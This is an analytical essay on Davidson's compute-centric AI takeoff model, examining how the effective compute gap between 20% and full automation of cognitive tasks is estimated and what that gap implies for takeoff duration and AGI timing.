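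Davidson's published summary separates the delay a change requires from the delay that actually occurs. Only the required delay affects the gap, and at both milestones a task counts as "readily" automatable only if that delay is at most one year. A task that would take three years to hand over to AI doesn't count until better AI brings that below one year.

As far as the definition is concerned, this answers the objection only for obstacles that better AI can remove. Suppose a hospital would need three years to reorganise its records for an AI trained with 10³¹ 2020-FLOP, but only ten months to adopt one trained with 10³³, which can use the records as they are. The task then requires 10³³ 2020-FLOP, because the extra compute replaces the reorganisation. If the three years were instead due to a slow approval process, no amount of training would shorten the delay, so it would be no reason to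 expect a narrower gap.

The objection still applies to Davidson's simulation, which assumes no delay between developing AI and using it. He lists this assumption as a limitation, but expects only short delays in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and don't have to win over distrustful customers.

### How much the obstacle narrows the gap

Davidson says only that this obstacle makes the gap "somewhat smaller and perhaps significantly smaller". The earlier estimate of how much cognitive work AI can do gives a rough idea of how much smaller. In its middle case, organisations could hand over half of the suitable work within a year, which put AI at 12%. If they could hand over all of it, the figure would be 24%, and AI would already have passed the 20% milestone. As things stand, AI probably needs another year or two to get there. Effective compute grows by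 about 1 OOM a year, so the obstacle raises the starting point by roughly 1 to 2 OOMs and narrows the gap by the same amount.

The assumption that organisations could hand over half the work is a guess, and agents that need less preparation would reduce the effect. For the gap to narrow by 4 OOMs, as in the toy model, most jobs would have to be far harder to divide than software development has been. The starting point of about 10³¹ 2020-FLOP already accounts for this obstacle, so forecasters who calculate the gap from it should not subtract anything more. The estimate of 5 OOMs from comparing kinds of task does not account for it, and would fall to 3 or 4 OOMs if it did.

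## Combining the evidence into a range

Davidson's evidence points to gaps from half an OOM to 8 OOMs, so his best guess of 4 depends on how he combined the evidence. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he lists eight factors and weights each from 1 to 5 by how much he relies on it.

| Factor | Davidson's reading of the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | Sets an upper limit, which is tight if AGI needs little compute | 5 |
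| Current AI capabilities | Constrain the starting point | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 (more if AGI needs a lot of compute) |
| Differences between kinds of task | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 |
| Progress within one field | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | Best guess 3 OOMs, 1 plausible | 2 |
| Human brains | Best guess 2–3 OOMs, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
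| Practical barriers to automating part of a job | Smaller than the other factors suggest | 4 |

Davidson's best guess, before he accounts for the AGI requirement, is 4 OOMs, and he wouldn't be surprised by 1 or 8. He says in a footnote that a weighted average based on an adjusted version of this table helped him reach that guess, but he doesn't explain the adjustments.

### What a weighted average gives

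Five of the factors have numbers that a forecaster can average. Counting "more than 5" as 5 and "2–3" as 2.5, the result is

(2 × 5 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2.5) / (2 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3) = 58.5 / 14 ≈ 4.2 OOMs.

This is a reconstruction, not Davidson's own calculation, but it comes close to his answer. The exact weights make little difference. Equal weights give 4.1 OOMs, and leaving out any one factor gives between 3.9 and 4.6.

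The relative weight given to the AI training and brain factors matters much more. The three AI training factors each have a value of 5 OOMs, while the two brain factors average 2.7 and have 5 of the 14 points of weight. Changing that weight could move the estimate anywhere from 2.7 OOMs, using only the brain factors, to 5 OOMs, using only the AI training factors.

Practical barriers have a weight of 4 but no estimate in OOMs, so the average leaves them out. If Davidson started from this average of 4.2 OOMs and ended at 4, he subtracted only 0.2 for the barriers. The earlier estimate, based on software development and the share of work that organisations could hand over, was 1 to 2 OOMs. Subtracting that instead would leave a gap of 2.2 to 3.2 OOMs. Davidson may instead have included the barriers in the average, where a value of 3.4 OOMs would bring it to exactly 4.

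In the 2023 summary, Davidson uses broader categories. He estimates about 5 OOMs from how AI abilities vary with training compute, about 2 from brains and more than 5 from horizon length, and these also average 4. He thinks a gap below about 2 OOMs would fit poorly with how AI has improved as compute has grown, and with the likelihood that AI is much better at some tasks than others. He doubts the gap is much above 5 OOMs because of the brain comparisons, but this reason is weaker because those comparisons support only a minimum.

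The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* sort the arguments into two groups. The large effect of brain size and the difficulty of automating a fifth of a job suggest a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs. The variety of tasks in the economy, AI's uneven abilities and the high cost of training some types of AI suggest 4 to 8 OOMs. Davidson's median on the slides, 3 to 4 OOMs, falls between the two groups.

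A middle estimate makes sense if the arguments are all noisy measurements of the same quantity, but they may instead be rival theories of how AI works. The gap might be 2 OOMs if ability grows with compute in AI the way it seems to grow with brain size, or 6 if AI's uneven abilities matter more. A forecaster who finds both theories plausible should give more probability to gaps near 2 and near 6 than to a gap of 4, even though the average is 4.

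### Taking the largest lower bound

The expert reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected to averaging the inputs at all, because several are lower bounds. If one survey shows that a mountain is at least 1,000 metres high and another shows that it is at least 3,000, the average of 2,000 is certainly too low. The reviewer would instead take roughly the largest bound.

Davidson accepts that the comparisons of brains, and of progress within one field, underestimate the gap. Under the reviewer's rule, the 2 to 3 OOMs from brains add nothing once other evidence supports a larger minimum. The largest minimum in the table is 5 OOMs, from horizon length. A forecaster who distrusts horizon length, as Davidson partly does, still has the stated minimums of 4 OOMs from single fields and 3 from differences between tasks. But the reviewer thinks the benchmark comparisons behind Davidson's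 best guess for differences between tasks give only a lower bound. Treating that best guess as a minimum would raise the figure for differences between tasks from 3 to 5 OOMs.

The largest of several lower bounds is still a lower bound, so the rule implies a gap of at least 5 OOMs, and a best guess would have to be higher. If the extra compute needed for reinforcement learning adds to the differences between language tasks, as the reviewer thinks it might, the minimum rises above 8 OOMs.

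Choosing the largest bound is sound when the bounds are certain, but these are rough estimates, and the largest tends to be the one with the biggest upward error. Suppose five estimates should all be 3 OOMs, and each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs. The largest will be 4.7 OOMs on average.

Another problem is that comparisons between tasks leave out practical barriers. Once a forecaster allows for them, a 5-OOM spread in difficulty is compatible with a gap of 3 or 4 OOMs.

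Later evidence also weakens some of the minimums in the table. Davidson's 4 OOMs for a single field falls to 2 or 3 if AI has to match an ordinary professional rather than the best in the world. The studies that best isolate the effect of brain size support a minimum of 1.5 to 3. The differences between language benchmarks still suggest about 3. Applying the reviewer's rule to these figures gives a minimum of about 3 OOMs before any reduction for practical barriers. This minimum is compatible with Davidson's best guess.

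The reviewer thought there was a good chance that new algorithmic tricks would produce AGI much sooner than Davidson's model predicted, in ways the model could not represent. The reviewer's criticism of the gap applies only if a model like Davidson's turns out to be roughly right.

### How much the factors overlap

Averaging estimates improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ. If five estimates each have a standard error of 2 OOMs and their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.9 OOMs. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 1.5 OOMs.

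Davidson's factors overlap considerably. His figures for language tasks, both within one field and between kinds of task, come mostly from OpenAI's early GPT models, and he reduced both by applying the same correction for how developers split compute between model size and data. Horizon length appears twice, since he thinks it explains part of the difference in training compute between AlphaStar and GPT-1. The two brain comparisons both assume that training compute grows with the square of brain size, so both results fall if it grows in proportion to size instead.

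A forecaster needs both the compute requirement for AGI and current AI capabilities to calculate one upper limit, so the two don't give separate limits. Horizon length also affects the compute requirement, because long horizons are one reason AGI might take so much compute.

The eight factors therefore provide perhaps three largely separate sources of evidence about the gap's size (AI performance, brains and the upper limit), plus an adjustment for practical barriers. Agreement between two estimates from the same source should add little confidence. Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs is almost as wide as the spread of figures in his table, which is reasonable because the evidence overlaps so much.

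### Why the median fell to 3.3 OOMs in the simulations

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations to account for uncertainty about the gap and the model's other inputs. For a typical input, half the draws fell between the low value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the high value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each half. With a low value of 1 OOM, a best guess of 4 and a high value of 8, a quarter of the gaps would be below 2.5 OOMs and a quarter above 6.

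He then rejected combinations that contradicted the state of AI at the time. If a simulation implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development, he redrew every input except the AGI requirement until the contradiction disappeared. This lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

For example, if a simulation paired an AGI requirement of 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP with an impossibly wide gap of 7 OOMs, Davidson's procedure would keep the requirement and draw another gap, perhaps of 2 OOMs. The procedure therefore kept low requirements in the sample but removed the wide gaps paired with them, and it removed almost none of the wide gaps paired with high requirements.

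Davidson did not redraw the AGI requirement because Bio Anchors had already adjusted its probabilities to reflect that transformative AI seemed far off. Adjusting them again would have counted the same evidence twice.

The rule no longer fits the facts in 2026. AI can probably do about 12% of cognitive tasks, so rejecting every simulation in which it can do more than 1% would remove the ones that match reality. The 5% limit for research and development also looks outdated, since AI now writes most of the code at some software companies. An updated rule would also have to reject simulations in which AI can do too little.

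A simplified example shows how this changes the result. Suppose AGI requires 10³⁰, 10³³, 10³⁶, 10³⁹ or 10⁴² 2020-FLOP, with equal probability, and gaps follow the distribution described above. For 2022, a simple substitute for Davidson's rule is that the 20% milestone must be above 10²⁷. For 2026, the milestone must be between 10²⁹ and 10³³, the range that recent evidence about AI's abilities supports.

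| AGI requirement (2020-FLOP) | Gaps allowed in 2022 | Gaps allowed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 1–3 OOMs | None, because leading training runs have probably passed this requirement |
| 10³³ | 1–6 OOMs | 1–4 OOMs |
| 10³⁶ | 1–8 OOMs | 3–7 OOMs |
| 10³⁹ | 1–8 OOMs | 6–8 OOMs |
| 10⁴² | 1–8 OOMs | None, because the gap would have to be at least 9 OOMs |

With the 2022 rule, the median gap is 3.1 OOMs, close to Davidson's 3.3. The 2026 rule excludes many of the narrow gaps that the 2022 rule allowed. For instance, if AGI needs 10³⁶ and AI is already approaching the 20% milestone, the gap can't be only 1 or 2 OOMs.

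Davidson's method of redrawing everything except the AGI requirement would also fail. The redrawing would never end for a requirement of 10⁴², because no gap in his range fits it. His reason for not redrawing the requirement no longer holds either, because the original Bio Anchors distribution predates everything that happened after 2020.

A forecaster therefore also has to revise the probabilities of the requirements. If the three that remain are still equally likely, the median gap is 4.8 OOMs. If each one loses probability in proportion to how many of its gaps the evidence has ruled out, the median is 3.9 OOMs. The exact figures depend on the five requirements chosen for the example, but both medians are higher than under the 2022 rule.

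In his strongest case for a slow transition to AGI, Davidson also considers reversing the usual inference, using evidence about the gap to set a minimum for the AGI requirement rather than using the requirement to limit the gap. If AI reaches the 20% milestone at 10³¹ and the gap is at least 3 OOMs, AGI needs at least 10³⁴. Someone confident that AGI needs only 10³³ would have to accept a gap of 2 OOMs or a 20% milestone below 10³¹.

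Whether to revise the estimate of the gap or of the requirement depends on which has better evidence. The biological comparisons behind the requirement differ by more than 16 OOMs, while the direct estimates of the gap in Davidson's table differ by less than 8. This favors using the gap to estimate the requirement at least as much as the reverse.

### Values in other forecasts

Published values for the gap depend partly on the accompanying AGI requirement. Davidson uses three pairs of gap and requirement when he compares his forecasts with those of Bio Anchors. His summary still gives 4 OOMs as the best guess, though its publisher now notes that some of the content may be outdated.

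| Forecast | AGI requirement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, low requirement | 10³³ | 3 OOMs |
| Davidson, main scenario | 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs |
| Davidson, high requirement | 10³⁹ | 6 OOMs |
| Davidson, median of simulations | Median of 10³⁶ | 3.3 OOMs |
| Slides | Not stated | 3.5 OOMs |
| *GATE* | 10³⁶·⁵ | 5.6–5.9 OOMs |

Forecasters who expect AGI to require relatively little compute should use smaller gaps than these, but recent training runs have made some pairings of a low requirement and a small gap untenable. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 paired an AGI requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ 2020-FLOP with a gap of 2 OOMs, which puts the 20% milestone at 3 × 10²⁷. The leading runs of 2026 are worth roughly 2 × 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP, though with a wide margin of error, so they have probably passed both figures without producing AGI.

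*GATE*, built by Epoch AI, has a wider gap than Davidson's main scenario. Its "FLOP gap fraction" is the gap divided by the number of OOMs between the compute of the largest initial training run and the AGI requirement. By default, that run uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, and AGI requires 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, which is 10.8 OOMs more. Epoch AI gives the fraction as 0.52 in one place and 0.55 in another, which makes the gap 5.6 or 5.9 OOMs. The suggested range for the fraction, 0.4 to 0.8, makes the gap 4.3 to 8.6 OOMs.

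Epoch AI had only weak evidence for these values. It reasoned that a decade of growth at recent rates would add 5 OOMs of compute, taking the largest run to about 10³⁰·⁵. It also reasoned that several studies expected AI to be able to automate a substantial share of work within that time. The remaining 6 OOMs are about 0.55 of the distance to AGI. Davidson's study was one of the several Epoch AI relied on, so GATE's figure doesn't independently support a wide gap.

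The figure also needs two corrections before a forecaster can compare it with Davidson's. In the simulation, AI starts with 10% of tasks, and the gap is measured from the point where that share begins to rise. The share then rises evenly with each OOM until it reaches 100%, so AI passes 20% after a ninth of the gap. Measured from 20%, the gap is 5.0 to 5.3 OOMs.

The other correction is to put both compute figures in the same units. Epoch AI took the AGI requirement from Cotra, who measured it with 2020 algorithms, but Epoch measures the initial training run with 2025 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, that run is about 240 times larger in 2020-FLOP, and AGI is only 8.4 OOMs away. With the same fractions, the gap falls from 5.6–5.9 OOMs to 4.4–4.6, even before correcting for the starting share. If efficiency instead grew sixfold each year,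 the gap would be 3.6–3.8 OOMs. Most of the apparent disagreement between GATE and Davidson therefore comes from the units.

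## What the size of the gap does to a forecast

A forecaster converts the gap into years by dividing it by the speed at which developers cross it:

takeoff time in years ≈ gap in OOMs / yearly growth of effective compute in OOMs.

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of the money spent on it, the operations each dollar buys and the efficiency of the algorithms, so its growth rate in OOMs a year is the sum of theirs. Davidson expected about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, while developers could still increase the share of the world's AI chips used in a single run, and about 0.4 once that share stopped rising. His average over a gap of 4 OOMs is roughly 0.5 OOMs a year.

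Growth has since been two to three times as fast. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, or 1.03 OOMs a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, and Ho and colleagues found that algorithms add a sixfold yearly gain. Together, these give 30-fold yearly growth, or 1.5 OOMs.

| Gap | At 0.5 OOMs a year | At 1.03 OOMs a year | At 1.5 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
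| 1 OOM | 2 years | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 4 OOMs | 8 years | 3.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 8 OOMs | 16 years | 7.8 years | 5.4 years |

The choice of growth rate changes the answer threefold, while the choice of gap within Davidson's range changes it eightfold.

The bottom right figure is the least plausible because it requires training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for more than five years, which would make the largest run about 6,000 times the size of today's. If growth slows as spending reaches its limits, wide gaps take disproportionately long to cross. Davidson's estimates show the same pattern, with a gap of 2 OOMs taking only two to three years, rather than the four his average rate implies, because developers could cover much of it by putting more of the world's chips into one run.

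### How AI's help with research shortens the crossing

The simple division gives 8 years for a gap of 4 OOMs. Extra bottlenecks in Davidson's full simulation, such as the time it takes for more research to produce better chips, raise this to about 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and economic growth in the simulation then reduces it to about 5 years.

Automation speeds up research by letting people concentrate on fewer tasks. If AI does half of all research tasks at least as productively as people did, the researchers can spend all their time on the other half, which doubles output. In general, automating a fraction f of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1 / (1 − f). Running far more AI copies than there were researchers raises output further, but the remaining human tasks limit the gain. Davidson's best guess for the maximum is the cube of this minimum, so automating half of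 the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8.

A rough calculation with the lower figure gives about the same speed-up as Davidson's simulations. Suppose the automated share, f, rises from 20% to 100% by the same amount with each OOM, and progress speeds up in proportion to research output. The average of 1 − f across the gap is then 0.4, so the crossing takes 40% as long as it would without AI's help, making it 2.5 times as fast.

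Applying this factor to recent growth would cut the time for 4 OOMs from 3.9 years to about 1.6. That is probably too short, because recent growth may already include some help from AI, and faster research doesn't immediately lead to more chip factories or shorten a training run that takes months.

### From one scenario to thousands

The 5-year estimate comes from a single scenario that uses Davidson's best guess for every input. When he varied all the inputs together, the median takeoff fell to about 3 years. One reason is that the median gap in those simulations is only 3.3 OOMs, which alone reduces takeoff to about 4 years. The other is that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI could already be doing much of that research when it reaches the 20% milestone.

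In the simulations reported in *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, but a tenth of takeoffs last less than 0.8 years and a tenth last more than 12.5. These figures leave out simulations in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100. The median year is 2038 for the 20% milestone and 2043 for full automation. Those dates are 5 years apart, rather than 2.9, because the difference between two medians is not usually the median difference. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians, with a takeoff of 3.6 years and AGI in 2045, perhaps from another version of the simulations.

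Davidson tested which inputs matter most by moving each one from its slow-takeoff value to its fast-takeoff value while keeping the others fixed. The AGI training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff time, followed by the gap. The next largest effects came from how much researchers get in each other's way when more of them work in parallel, and how much software improves for a given increase in research. Lowering the median training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ 2020-FLOP leaves less room for wide gaps and reduces the median takeoff to 1.7 years.

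Davidson's personal estimates include factors the simulation leaves out. His median is still 3 years, but he gives a 10% chance to a takeoff shorter than about four months and 10% to one longer than 20 years. Most of the extra probability of a very fast takeoff comes from a possible sudden jump in ability, which could take AI across even a wide gap quickly. Much of the probability of a slow takeoff comes from delays in collecting data and putting AI to use. A wide gap therefore makes a slow takeoff more likely but not certain.

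### Why a wider gap can bring AGI sooner

In Davidson's model, widening the gap while keeping the AGI requirement fixed makes takeoff longer but brings AGI forward. Suppose AGI requires 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP. With a gap of 2 OOMs, AI reaches the 20% milestone at 10³⁴. With a gap of 6, it reaches it at 10³⁰, which developers get to years earlier. Useful AI then attracts investment and speeds up research over the last 6 OOMs instead of only the last 2. In Davidson's experiments with the model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed AGI by about three years.

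His comparison with Bio Anchors illustrates the effect. The Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, a somewhat lower bar than AGI.

| AGI requirement (2020-FLOP) | Gap | Date in Bio Anchors | Date in Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ delays the Bio Anchors date by 12 years but Davidson's by only 6. This is partly because Davidson pairs the higher requirement with a wider gap, so the requirement for the 20% milestone rises by only 1 OOM. He concludes that avoiding AGI until 2060 would probably take both a high requirement and a narrow gap.

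Whether a wider gap delays AGI in a forecast depends on which quantity the forecaster fixes. In 2023 Davidson started with a distribution for the AGI requirement and worked backwards to the 20% milestone. By late 2026 AI is close enough to 20% that the milestone is easier to locate than the AGI requirement. If the milestone lies at 10³¹ and the leading runs are worth about 2 × 10³⁰, developers will reach it in the second half of 2027 at 1.03 OOMs a year. Without any further speed-up, a gap of 1 OOM puts AGI in 2028, a gap of 4 in 2031 and a gap of 8 in 2035. A forecaster who starts from the milestone should therefore expect a wider gap to delay AGI.

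### The seventh-root rule

The model also needs to know how much compute AI requires to do 5% or 50% of tasks. A critic who examined the code found that it derives all these levels from the gap and the AGI requirement. The code takes the seventh root of the gap and divides the AGI requirement by different powers of it. For a gap of g OOMs,

log₁₀ C(x%) = log₁₀ C(100%) − k × g / 7,

where k is 4 for 50% of tasks, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10%, 9.5 for 5% and 10.5 for the point where automation begins. Between these levels, the model draws straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

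In the main scenario, g is 4 and AGI requires 10³⁶, so AI can do 10% of tasks at 36 − 8.5 × 4/7, or about 10³¹·¹. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks will need enormous amounts of reinforcement learning, and raises the AGI requirement to 10³⁹. The forecaster's estimate for the first fifth of tasks hasn't changed, so the 20% milestone stays at 10³² and the gap grows to 7 OOMs. The seventh root of the gap is now 10, and the 10% level falls to 39 − 8.5, or 10³⁰·⁵.

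| Share of tasks | Main scenario | Harder late tasks, original code | Harder late tasks, critic's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 10³³·⁷ | 10³⁵ | 10³⁶·⁷ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 10³¹·¹ | 10³⁰·⁵ | 10³¹·¹ |
| 5% | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10²⁹·⁵ | 10³⁰·⁶ |
| Start of automation | 10³⁰ | 10²⁸·⁵ | 10³⁰ |

Making the last tasks harder in the model also makes the early ones easier, though no evidence about the early tasks supports that change. This matters because Davidson assumes that investment surges once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. The compute needed to reach that point falls from about 10³⁰·⁷ to 10²⁹·⁷, which brings the surge forward by roughly two and a half years. The shape of the curve therefore explains some of the tendency for wide gaps to bring AGI sooner.

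The rule would let a forecaster calculate the gap before AI reached 20%. If going from 10% to 20% of tasks took 1 OOM, the gap would have to be 7 / 1.5, or 4.7 OOMs, however hard the remaining tasks were.

The critic's alternative sets the levels below 20% as fixed fractions of the 20% requirement. It matches the original in the main scenario, but making late tasks harder no longer changes the requirements for early ones. In the example with a 7-OOM gap, takeoff lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6.

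The two curves also give different forecasts when the gap is narrow. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² and a training trick then takes it almost immediately to AGI. The original code pushes the early levels up towards 10³². This delays the surge in investment by three years, so AGI arrives only a little over a year sooner than in the main scenario. With the critic's curve, the surge isn't delayed and AGI arrives 3.4 years sooner. Takeoff lasts less than a year with either curve, so in this case the choice of curve mostly affects when AGI arrives.

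Davidson's approach has some merit, because if tasks above 20% need similar amounts of compute, tasks below 20% may too, and the critic's curve rules out any such connection. But Davidson expected the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the gap, while his code makes the whole distance from the start of automation to 20% half the size of the gap. Neither curve is based on measurements of real tasks. The critic offers the alternative curve mainly to show how much the forecast depends on an assumption that users of the model may not notice.

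The critic also questions whether slower takeoff would bring AGI forward in the real world. Changing only the gap assumes that whatever widened it affects nothing else. If a shortage of good data holds up the hardest tasks, for instance, investors may lose interest and progress may slow. The critic raised the gap to 7 OOMs, made AI labour a poorer substitute for human research and removed the option of trading training for thinking time. AGI then arrived later than in the main scenario, even though its training requirement was still 10³⁶. The link between a wide gap and early AGI therefore depends on the assumption that AI's early successes will speed up the rest of the work.

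### Forecasts that start from other milestones

Many newer forecasts measure takeoff between different points. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes one by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That forecast runs from an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group estimates that this takes 1.5 years at full speed.

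Multiplying those 1.5 years by recent growth would not give an estimate of Davidson's gap. An AI that fully automates software engineering could probably do many other kinds of work too, so it might be well past 20% of cognitive tasks, though it might be below 20% if its abilities were concentrated in programming. The endpoint is also higher than Davidson's, which requires AI only to match a human professional.

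The growth rate is a further problem, because AI would be speeding up its own development throughout the period. In Gan's scenario, which builds on the group's figures, computing power doubles every six months, so it grows by 0.9 OOMs in a year and a half. If training runs grew at the same rate and algorithms improved sixfold a year, effective compute would rise by 2.1 OOMs in that time. If algorithms improved three times as fast on a logarithmic scale, it would rise by 4.4 OOMs, so the same takeoff time is compatible with a gap of either size.

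Even within Davidson's simulations, the length of the transition depends on the milestones chosen. The median time from 20% to 100% is 2.9 years for tasks in the whole economy but 4.3 years for tasks in AI research and chip design. The median time from AI doubling humanity's cognitive output to multiplying it tenfold is 2.1 years. To convert any of these times into an effective compute gap, a forecaster would need to know how much effective compute the largest training run used at both milestones.
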